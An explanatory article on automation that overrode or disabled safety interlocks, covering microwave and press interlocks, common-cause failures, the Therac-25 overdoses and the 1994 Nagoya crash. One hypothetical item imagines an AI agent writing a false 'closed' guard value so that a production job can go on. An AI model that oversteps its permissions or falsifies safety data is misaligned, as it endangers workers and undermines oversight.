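# Automated control systems that overrode or disabled safety interlocks: the documented failures, their causes, and the fictional versions

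## What a safety interlock is, and how automation can defeat one

A safety interlock is a device or software logic that prevents a hazardous action unless set conditions are met. Interlocks keep a microwave oven from running with its door open, a stamping press from closing on a hand, and a radiotherapy machine from firing its beam when the parts that shape the beam are out of place. They guard against human mistakes and machine faults, including faults in the automatic equipment that runs the machine. Sometimes that equipment, or its design, defeats the interlock. Investigators have documented such failures in radiotherapy, aviation, road vehicles, railways and chemical plants, and since 2025 in AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Novels and films depict similar failures, but in them the machine intends to take over.

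### Two everyday interlocks

Most people own a device with safety interlocks, the microwave oven. The US regulation for these ovens, eCFR's *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, defines a safety interlock as a device meant to prevent the oven from generating microwaves when someone could reach into the cavity. Every oven must have at least two. FDA's *Microwave Ovens* explains that they stop the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door.

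Besides requiring two interlock switches, the regulation addresses what could defeat both. At least one interlock must be placed where neither a finger nor a straight object 10 centimetres long can operate it. The failure of a single mechanical or electrical part must not disable all the interlocks. A monitor must also check one or both interlocks and, if one fails, disable the oven until someone repairs it.

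The second example is the interlocked guard on a mechanical power press, a factory machine that shapes metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a die. A clutch connects the slide to the motor's motion. Under *Mechanical power presses*, a standard from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, the guard must connect to the clutch control so that the clutch cannot engage unless the guard is in position. The guard must also stay shut until the die has closed or the slide has stopped.

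Some presses use a sensing field in place of a solid guard, and a hand that enters the field stops the slide. The standard requires the field to be further from the die than a hand would travel while the press stops, assuming a hand speed of 63 inches per second. A press that takes a quarter of a second to stop therefore needs its sensing field nearly 16 inches away. If the brake wears and the press takes longer to stop, the interlock may no longer stop the slide before a hand reaches the die, even though every switch in it still works.

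### Control, protection and the safe state

A control system is the equipment and software that run a process or vehicle in normal operation. A protection system is equipment or software meant to stop the process, or keep it within limits, when control fails. Process plants often have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the process down when a reading passes a limit.

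*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides protection systems into trips and interlocks. A trip detects that the plant has moved past a set point and brings it back or shuts it down. An interlock blocks a dangerous action before it starts, whether an operator or the process control system initiates it. An interlock releases by itself once conditions are right, whereas a trip should stay tripped unless the designers can justify an automatic reset.

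Both kinds of protection aim at a safe state, such as beam off or train stopped, that the system should return to when something goes wrong. Good designs make this the resting condition. The OSHA standard requires that a press's brake need outside power to release, so a power cut stops the press. Other protections have to act, and HSE gives the examples of injecting an inhibitor into a chemical process and supplying emergency cooling. It warns that these measures depend heavily on utilities like electricity, which can fail at the same time as everything else. Aircraft in flight are harder still to protect because they have no resting condition.

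A bypass is any arrangement or event that lets a hazardous action go ahead without the interlock's check. Some bypasses are legitimate. On a press with a sensing field, OSHA permits "muting" while the slide is rising, because the hazard is absent during that part of the stroke. This lets finished parts come out and new metal go in without stopping the machine. Other bypasses are improvised, as in a case that HSE inspector Steve Shaw described in a talk reported by the trade magazine Operations Engineer. A mixing machine discharged into a movable vessel, with a latch and a proximity switch to permit the discharge. When the factory brought in a type of vessel without a latch, someone defeated the switch by placing a metal cover over it. The machine ran without incident until a supervisor looked through the discharge flap and knocked the cover off, and the flap closed on him.

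Protections can also activate when there is no danger, and the harm from these false activations goes beyond lost production. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, described a radiation facility where, for years, faulty switches and other malfunctions had caused the interlocks to block entry. The workers came to believe that a blocked entry meant another malfunction rather than an exposed radiation source, so they circumvented the interlocks.

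### What independence is worth

A safety interlock is independent if a fault in the control system cannot also disable it. When one fault or event disables both, this is called a common-cause failure.

The same thing can happen between two interlocks, and it has happened even in the microwave oven, with its doubled switches and monitor. *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, a letter to manufacturers by Robert Britain of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes an oven in which a bare connector slipped off its terminal, touched the next one and welded itself to it. The second terminal's power came from the supply line and bypassed the interlocks, so the oven ran with its door open. After the manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, the agency concluded that the incident was isolated. Three incidents of miswired ovens prompted another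 letter, in which Britain recommended putting one interlock on each side of the electrical supply.

An FDA letter collected with Britain's describes a later case, in which a laboratory worker used a household oven to heat corrosive chemicals. The vapours damaged all three safety switches, which were exposed to the same air. A spring broke in the primary interlock, a contact came off in the secondary, and the spring in the monitor went brittle. Each switch failed in the dangerous direction.

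The interlocks that matter most for automation are those in process plants. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* describes a leak at an ammonia plant on 1 August 1997. An electrical fault falsely signalled that a compressor had shut down. The signal closed the valve that drained liquid ammonia from a scrubber, a vessel for removing unwanted gases. The scrubber filled, and the local system that normally released those gases released liquid ammonia instead. No alarm sounded on the local control system, and the safety system depended on the process control system. The leak poisoned field operators. Afterwards the plant replaced the compressor signal with a safety mechanism independent of the process controller.

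Such a dependence raises the accident rate. Suppose a control system fails dangerously once in 10 years, or 0.1 times a year, and the interlock behind it fails on 1 demand in 100. If the two failures are independent, accidents occur 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or about once in 1,000 years.

Now suppose that 10% of control failures also disable the interlock. In that tenth of cases nothing stands between the fault and the accident. In the remaining nine tenths the interlock still fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate becomes

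0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year,

or about once in 92 years. A modest overlap has cost a factor of nearly eleven.

A better interlock would barely help. Even with a perfect one, the shared failures would still occur at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years. Keeping the original interlock but cutting the overlap from 10% to 1% lengthens the interval to about 500 years.

The inputs are realistic. HSE does not accept claims that an ordinary control system, one without safety functions, fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. It also says that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on about 1 demand in 10. If that operator replaced the interlock, an accident would occur about once in 100 years. An interlock that shares a tenth of the control system's failures therefore protects about as well as a person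 responding to an alarm.

Engineers use the safety integrity levels (SIL) in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, to grade how reliably a safety function must work. The levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, a SIL 1 function that acts only when needed fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function fails on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The interlock in the calculation is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If it shares a tenth of the control system's failures, it fails on almost 11% of demands, which is too often even for SIL 1.

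The figures apply only to random hardware failures, such as a spring that breaks, and this limit matters for nearly every accident involving software. As itemis, a software company, notes in its glossary, nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to a fault in the specification or the program, so the standard requires stricter development methods at each higher level. A specification error is a fault in what engineers required the software to do, not in how programmers coded it. Software with such an error does the wrong thing whenever the triggering conditions recur, and so does a second copy. HSE therefore recommends diversity between protections, meaning different technology, manufacturers or software.

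### Five ways automation and a protection come into conflict

A hypothetical factory has converted a press to computer control, with an automatic feeder and a guard that must be shut before each stroke. The guard can fail to protect people in five ways, each of which resembles failures in the documented accidents.

1. Designers remove or weaken the protection to suit the automation. The guard switch keeps halting the feeder, so the engineers leave it out of the new design, or they let the control computer check the guard in place of a separate circuit. The decision is a person's. The machine overrides nothing, because by the time it runs there is less to override. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose designers entrusted to software the checks that hardware had once made, lost its independence in this way.

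2. A fault in operation skips the check or loses its data. The computer restarts after a dip in the power and carries on with an old record that the guard is shut, or two parts of the program run in an unlucky order and the stroke begins before the check. Nobody has decided anything. OSHA has a requirement aimed at this danger, which it calls control reliability: where it applies, a failure inside the control system must leave the press able to stop, and must prevent the next stroke until someone corrects the fault.

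3. The protection works as specified on a false reading. A sensor reports a hand where there is none, and the press stops. On a press this wastes a piece of metal. Where the protective action is itself dangerous at the wrong moment, the false activation can cause the accident or block the response that would have prevented it. What the automation defeats in such a case is often another protection, namely the trained person at the controls. HSE counts an operator as part of the safety system wherever a safety function requires that person to act.

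4. An attacker reprograms it. Someone gains access to the controller and rewrites its logic, so that the guard still appears healthy on the screen and no longer stops anything. Failure rates do not help here, since the attacker chooses the moment. An attacker who reaches both the control system and the protection can also disable them together, and then the shared fraction in the calculation above is no longer a tenth but the whole.

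5. An AI agent pursuing a task goes past it. A manager tells the agent to have 10,000 parts ready by morning and gives it access to the controller's settings. The guard signal is holding up the job, and the agent writes a false value, "closed", into the record. No part has broken, no outsider has broken in, and no one asked for that step. In practice the restrictions on an agent are mostly software themselves, such as a permission setting, a closed network or a request for human approval, and the agent's own tools may be able to reach them.

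The five can combine in one accident. An engineer who moves a check from a separate circuit into the control program weakens the protection through a design choice, and also makes it possible for a later programming fault to skip the check. The programming fault is then easy to blame because it came last, although a separate circuit would have caught it.

### What counts as a case

A failure counts as a case here if an official body or scholars investigated it and the automation or its design defeated the protection. The corroded oven is excluded because chemicals destroyed its switches and no automation was involved. Removal by design still counts, even though a person made the decision, because the protection is missing from the automation itself on every run, even if no one at the machine touches a guard.

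In the more familiar case, workers bypass an interlock by hand when the automation would have kept them safe. Shaw, in the talk that Operations Engineer reported, called the defeating of safeguards common, and said that some safeguards invite it because they are not fit for purpose. CSB's *Sterigenics* (2006), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes a case at a plant in Ontario, California, that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, an explosive gas. After each cycle a computer emptied the chamber once, which removed only 55 to 60% of the gas, and then flushed out the rest in a series of gas washes. The door was safe to open only after the washes, because opening it sent the chamber's air to a pollution-control unit with an open flame. On 19 August 2004 two technicians finished a test with 125 pounds of gas and no products in the chamber. They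 believed that the washes served only to clear gas out of products, and asked to skip them. Their supervisor agreed and told one of them the password that overrode the sequence, which the computer would otherwise have completed. About 50 pounds of gas remained, at a concentration of roughly 18%. Ethylene oxide can explode at 2.6%, and no instrument in the chamber measured the concentration. The gas reached the flame, the fire ran back through the duct, and the chamber exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room; by luck, nobody was working near the chambers. In its public statement CSB (2006) faulted the company for giving the supervisor authority to bypass safety systems without making sure that he understood the danger. The plant's 1993 hazard analysis had covered a door opening with gas inside, but listed the consequence as "no effect" on the ground that the automatic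 controls would prevent harm.

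## Interlocks replaced by software: the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Its state-owned maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had removed many of the previous model's hardware interlocks and replaced them with software. Regulators ordered changes to the machine, but according to the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson (1995) in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, no official body investigated the accidents. So the standard account is a scholarly paper, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and government files. Leveson and Turner had to infer much of what they report about AECL's software development.

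### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons accelerated to between 5 and 25 million electronvolts (MeV). For deeper tumours, it fired 25 MeV electrons at a target to produce X-rays.

The raw electron beam is narrow and dangerous to living tissue, so each mode needed its own equipment between the accelerator and the patient. In electron mode, scanning magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped flattener behind the target evened out the X-rays. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

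A rotating turntable moved this equipment into the beam path. One position held the scanning magnets, and another held the target and flattener. Each also had an ion chamber, which measures the dose. The third position, called field light, held a mirror and a lamp that showed where the beam would strike, so that the operator could position the patient. It had no ion chamber, because nobody expected the beam to be on in this position.

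The basic hazard of any such two-mode machine is that the beam can fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position. An interlock has to keep the beam off unless the turntable's position matches the mode.

### From circuits to code

AECL and a French company, CGR, had built the earlier Therac-20 by adding a minicomputer to an older CGR machine. The computer was added for convenience, and the machine could run without it. The Therac-20 kept the usual hardware protections, which included independent circuits to monitor the scanning of the electron beam and mechanical interlocks for the rest of the machine.

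AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of those protections. The computer both moved the turntable and checked its position by reading three small switches. The same software was now the control system and much of the protection, so the two were no longer independent.

Leveson and Turner found that a single programmer had written this software in assembly language over several years, starting from the code of an earlier machine, the Therac-6. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode. The program ran several tasks concurrently, which exchanged information through shared variables without proper synchronisation. The outcome could therefore depend on which task acted first, a fault called a race condition.

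In March 1983 AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to its possible causes. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors. They included failures of the computer's hardware but left out any remaining errors in its software. They gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure.

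Two conveniences in the operator's console also contributed to the accidents. After operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key, so they could complete the form with a quick series of presses. Also, when the software classed a fault as minor, the machine only paused, and the operator could press "P" to resume up to five times before a full reset became necessary.

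The Therac-25 often paused during treatment. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain them. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to them. Her instructors had also told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

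### The six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. The doses below are in rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation (100 rads make 1 gray). A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills half of the people who receive it, though the effect of a dose to a small area depends on the tissue.

| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Cause |
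|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Loss of a breast and of the use of an arm and shoulder | Not established |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Death from cancer in November; the overdose had destroyed the hip | Not established; probably software |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but much lower than in the 1987 case | Skin ulcer and dead tissue, repaired by surgery; minor disability | Not established |
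| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; death from complications five months later | Editing fault |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's test of the fault | Death from brain injury three weeks later | Editing fault |
| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April from complications; the patient already had terminal cancer | Counter fault |

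On this evidence, three patients died from the overdoses or their complications. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on software failures, reports at least six confirmed deaths, but the case histories do not support that count. The Hamilton patient died of cancer, according to the autopsy, and two of the other patients survived their injuries.

The dose figures are approximate. When clinics later simulated the faults, the totals varied enormously because the software started the beam at very different pulse rates on different machines.

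### Tyler: the edit that the program missed

The Therac-25 at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years by 21 March 1986. That day, a man came in for his ninth session, which was to deliver 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to get back to the bottom of the screen.

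Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the program did from the description that AECL gave the FDA:

1. When the cursor first reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task set a flag to show that data entry was complete. It had already stored the chosen mode, X-ray, in a two-byte variable.
2. The data-entry routine read one byte of that variable, loaded the beam settings for X-rays, and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about 8 seconds.
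3. Within those 8 seconds the operator changed the mode to electron and returned to the command line. The screen and the stored variable now both showed electron mode.
4. Another task read the other byte of the variable and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The magnet routine had a step that looked for edits, but it looked only while a certain flag was set. The program cleared that flag after the first of several magnets instead of the last, and so it missed any later edit.
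6. The data-entry routine finished, found the "complete" flag set, and passed control to the next phase. That flag recorded only that the cursor had once reached the command line, and gave no sign that the operator had since left it to make a change.

The machine then had the beam settings for X-rays and the turntable position for electrons. The software appears to have had no check comparing the two. The console showed "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.

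A concentrated, high-current electron beam struck the patient with no target or flattener in its way. A monitoring circuit shut the beam off only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads over an area about a centimetre across, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

The console then showed only 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, because so much radiation had reached the ion chambers that they saturated and gave a low reading. It also showed "Malfunction 54" and a pause. The operator pressed "P", as she usually did, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to fetch help. She could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

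Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again.

The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will. Fast editing triggered it, so overdoses became more likely as operators gained practice at the keyboard. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him he had to type quickly. Testers who typed carefully would probably have missed it too.

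### Yakima: the check that lapsed on every 256th pass

The program had no check that could have caught the mismatch at Tyler, but in the accident at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital nine months later, it skipped a check that could have.

On 17 January 1987 a patient there was to receive 86 rads in all: two exposures of 4 and 3 rads to check the position on film, then 79 rads of X-rays. After the film exposures, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position.

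While the machine waited for its settings to agree, a set-up routine ran several hundred times for each treatment. On every pass it added 1 to a variable called Class3. A separate interlock task then read Class3. If the value was not zero, the task checked the turntable's position and recorded a fault if it was wrong. If the value was zero, the task skipped the check.

Class3 occupied one byte, or eight binary digits, which can hold values only from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives 256, which needs a ninth digit. The byte had no room for it and kept only the eight zeros. With the turntable still in the field-light position, the passes ran as follows:

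| Pass | Class3 before | Class3 after adding 1 | Turntable check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Runs | Fault recorded, beam blocked |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Runs | Fault recorded, beam blocked |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 255 | 254 | 255 | Runs | Fault recorded, beam blocked |
| 256 | 255 | 0 | Skipped | No fault recorded, beam allowed |
| 257 | 0 | 1 | Runs | Fault recorded, beam blocked |

The overdose happened because the operator gave the "set" command just as the variable Class3 returned to zero. The machine fired at its full 25 MeV with no target in the beam path and no scanning, and the beam scattered off the field-light mirror. The console showed no dose because the field-light position had no ion chamber. The machine then paused, and the operator pressed "P" to proceed. AECL estimated that each of the two attempts delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads.

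The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If each pass took one cycle, the program skipped the check for about a tenth of a second every 26 seconds. Such a short gap would help explain why thousands of hours of use had not exposed the fault, and why investigators could not reproduce the overdose at first. AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

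### The same bug behind hardware interlocks

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 had the same software fault but different protection, which allows a comparison that is rare in accident research. After the second Tyler overdose, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. The centre used it to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran for months without trouble.

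Borger found that new students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced them to the bug that had caused the Tyler overdoses. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because independent circuits monitored the electron beam's scanning and prevented the beam from turning on.

The comparison with the Therac-20 is strong evidence about the Tyler fault, because the Chicago machine's circuits blocked the same error that killed two patients in Texas. It does not cover the counter fault at Yakima, which nobody reported finding in a Therac-20.

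The comparison also shows a risk of reusing code. The Therac-20's software had a record free of injuries partly because of the machine's hardware. The interlocks had also hidden the bug, because a blown fuse looks like an electrical problem, and the Chicago machine had been blowing fuses since the centre acquired it. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until someone found the shared bug.

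In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues repeated the comparison in a mathematical model. They described the terminal, beam and turntable as sets of states with permitted steps between them, and required the flattener to be in place whenever an X-ray beam fired. The Therac-25 met this requirement as long as the nurse followed the normal sequence of keystrokes, so a standard verification would have passed it.

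They then added steps outside that sequence and calculated the largest sets of additions that each machine could tolerate. The Therac-25 remained safe if the nurse repeatedly pressed "enter" or the up arrow after choosing a mode, but it was strictly less robust than the Therac-20, which tolerated all the same deviations and more. The difference pointed to the editing bug, and once the researchers corrected the bug in the model, the two machines were equally robust. The researchers built the model from the published account of the accidents, so they already knew about the bug, whereas AECL's engineers in 1983 would have had to think of modelling a nurse who changes her mind after choosing a mode.

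The number of deviations to test also grows exponentially with the size of the system. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, count 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of deviations for a factory cell with one machine and one storage place. In three case studies, including one of the Therac-25, they used language models to select the physically plausible deviations and then applied an exact check to those. The guarantee covers only the deviations the language models selected.

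### How AECL answered the reports

AECL received the first warning within weeks of the first overdose, when Tim Still, the physicist at the clinic in Marietta, asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without the scanning that spreads the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him this was impossible. The patient sued in November 1985, but AECL did not investigate.

At Hamilton the machine paused five times, displaying "no dose" each time, and the operator pressed "P" after each of the first four pauses. AECL could not reproduce the event. It suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position, and found that a single failed switch could produce an ambiguous signal. It changed the design to tolerate one such failure, and in September 1985 told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But in its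 final report to the FDA, AECL wrote that it could not be firm about the cause.

Leveson and Turner suspect that the figure came from multiplying the failure probability of a switch, typically about 1 in 100,000, by those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation leaves out the software, which still moved the turntable and checked its position. In an internal report on the January 1987 overdose, FDA official Ed Miller wrote that the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident. If he was right, the switch that AECL improved had not caused that accident.

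In December 1985 a patient at the next clinic, in Yakima, developed red stripes on her hip. The staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. The physicist later wrote that they had not believed in an overdose because AECL had added safety devices, and he quoted the company's claim that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude. When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company replied with two pages of technical reasons why its machine could not have caused the injury. It added that there had apparently been no similar cases, although the Hamilton accident had happened seven months earlier.

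In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended the right remedy, a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation regulator requested one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January 1986, but AECL did not install it. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment instead of pausing it, but AECL only cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

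After the second Tyler overdose, AECL wrote to users, telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and declared the machine defective. AECL spent months revising its plans and still had not made the changes when the January 1987 overdose occurred at Yakima. An AECL manager later said the changes would have prevented that overdose.

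In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise users to stop routine treatment, and the advice stood until August. The FDA had concluded that software alone was not enough to keep the machine safe. AECL's final plan included the independent protections the first design lacked: a hardware circuit to stop the beam after one excessive pulse, a turntable position sensor that operators could read, and an interlock that blocked X-ray mode unless the target and flattener were in place. A later safety analysis led to hardware interlocks for beam scanning and energy selection, because a consultant who inspected the code for those functions could not be confident it was reliable.

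### What Leveson and Turner blame

Leveson and Turner object to accounts that blame a software error and stop there. Repairing each bug as it appeared did not make the machine safe, they argue, because complex software will always contain another one. They name several causes:

- AECL relied on software for safety and removed the hardware interlocks, so that one programming error could lead to an accident.
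- It reused code on the assumption that long use had shown it to be safe, although safety belongs to the whole machine in which code runs.
- Its software engineering was poor, with little documentation, an overcomplicated design and hardly any testing of separate parts.
- Its management had no procedure for following up reports of accidents.
- It produced unrealistic risk figures and then believed them.

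The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. The Therac-20 supports the first directly, and letters between AECL, the clinics and the regulators document the neglected reports. The evidence for the judgement on software engineering is less direct, because AECL never released its source code to users and its employees could tell lawyers nothing about the programmer's education or experience. Some of it comes from AECL's quality assurance manager, who told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours and, when they questioned him, explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

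The Therac-25's operating history was a poor substitute for analysis. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), a paper on when past operation can count as proof of safety, says the machine ran for about 50,000 hours, apparently without fault. Even the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, would have required 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Leveson describes AECL's mistake as confusing reliability with safety. The software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, so it was highly reliable by the usual measure.

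Leveson and Turner call the confusing console a side issue, though it has attracted much attention. Clearer messages might have spared some patients a second dose but could not have prevented the first.

### Thirty years later

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reviewed each of these causes and found little improvement. Engineers still often replaced hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Software often controlled the hardware backups that remained. Overconfidence in reused code was still widespread, and radiotherapy machines were still overdosing patients.

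She did report that logging has improved. The Therac-25 had too little memory to keep a useful log of its own actions, but such logs are now common. The difficulty now is finding the dangerous trend in all that data before an accident happens.

She criticised risk figures more harshly than she had in 1993. She wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in thirty years, someone had used a probability estimate to persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur. Her counterexample was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or test, and so excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that SUBSAFE covered. The programme also has other requirements,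 so this record cannot show how much the rule about probabilities contributed.

Although the Therac-25 is famous for its coding errors, Leveson wrote that nearly all accidents involving software come from specification errors. Most standards for safety-critical software nevertheless concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. Her article relies on her expert judgement from long experience and gives no count of accidents by cause. She considered the FDA's first response to the Therac-25 impressive but its later oversight of medical software weak, with more attention to reporting accidents than to preventing them.

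## Automation that kept acting against the pilots: Nagoya 1994 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and crashed on its approach to Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. During the approach, the autopilot had been raising the nose while the first officer pushed it down. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function kept lowering the nose while the pilots pulled it up. Unlike the Therac-25's software, the automation on these aircraft did what its designers had specified. No part of the Airbus had failed, and on each 737 MAX the trouble began with a false reading from one sensor.

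### Two surfaces on one tail

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, with a hinged flap called the elevator along its rear edge. The pilot's control column moves the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose quickly. Holding the elevator off centre takes constant force, so the pilot or the autopilot trims the aircraft by slowly tilting the whole stabilizer until the aircraft keeps its attitude without any push or pull on the column.

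The stabilizer is more powerful than the elevator because it is bigger. On the A300 it has about three times the elevator's area, according to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the Nagoya accident. If the two surfaces move in opposite directions, their effects cancel at first, and the aircraft flies much as before while the column gets heavier. Once the elevator reaches the end of its travel, or the pilot can push no harder, the stabilizer determines whether the nose rises or falls.

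### One hundred seconds at Nagoya

Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the accident from the flight recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The times below count from the first mistake.

1. At about 1,070 feet the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the automatic systems to abandon the landing and climb. The lever is just below the knob of the thrust lever, and it moves in the same direction as a thrust lever that a pilot is pulling back. Thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path.
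2. After 13 seconds one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, perhaps for help in regaining the path. The aircraft was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots began to fly a climb.
3. On the captain's orders the first officer kept pushing the column. This moved the elevator, but the autopilots still controlled the stabilizer and tilted it from 5.3 degrees to its nose-up limit of 12.3 degrees. He apparently pressed the trim switch on his control wheel three times, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is on.
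4. After 44 seconds the first officer disconnected the autopilots. The stabilizer stayed at its limit, and he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.
5. After 52 seconds an anti-stall protection set maximum thrust because the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The engines hang below the wing, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further.
6. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, but the aircraft climbed. He gave up the landing and applied full thrust. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever.

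The stabilizer reached its limit in only 18 seconds, according to NTSB (1994), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the FAA. The captain never seems to have realised what position it was in. When he had the controls, he used the trim switch only in short bursts.

### Why pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot

A force of 15 kilograms on the A300's control column disconnected the autopilot in most modes. Airbus had designed this feature after a 1985 incident in which a crew pushed against the autopilot and the stabilizer ran to its limit. But the feature did not work in go-around mode or during the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. In those modes a pilot could move the elevator against the autopilot without disconnecting it. The autopilot then moved the stabilizer to return the aircraft to the flight path the pilot was trying to leave.

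Airbus intended the override to protect pilots if the autopilot malfunctioned, but its manual warned them not to override an autopilot that was working normally. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission pointed out that the manual did not explain how to tell the two situations apart. It also thought the captain's years on the Boeing 747 might have led him to expect that he could override the autopilot safely.

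A warning sound could have alerted the crew. In the original design, a "whooler" sounded whenever the stabilizer kept moving, in manual or automatic flight. The British aviation authority complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce this, but Airbus removed the sound entirely for flight under autopilot. That left two indicators and two turning wheels on the centre pedestal to show the movement, all out of view when the pilots looked at the runway and hard to see in a dark cockpit.

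Airbus had two more warnings that the gap was dangerous. In 1989 a crew approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around lever and ended up more than 35 degrees nose-up. In 1991 an A310 near Moscow pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots, and it climbed steeply four times before its crew regained control. In June 1993 Airbus issued a software change that made the 15-kilogram disconnect work in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight control computer next needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the accident. The commission concluded that the change would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of the dangerous condition.

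The FAA's account describes the Japanese inquiry as focused primarily on crew error. Seven of the commission's twelve causes concern what the pilots did or failed to understand, but for two of those the commission also blamed the design of the lever and the unclear manual. The remaining causes include the missing warning, the change that had not been installed, and the failure of Airbus and the French authorities to require that change.

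The NTSB compared the A300 with Boeing and Douglas aircraft, which had several ways to disconnect the autopilot or stop the trim that worked at any altitude and in any mode. One, which the A300 lacked in 1994, was a set of cutout switches that interrupted electric trim when the pilot moved the column far enough in the opposite direction.

### How MCAS got past the column cutout

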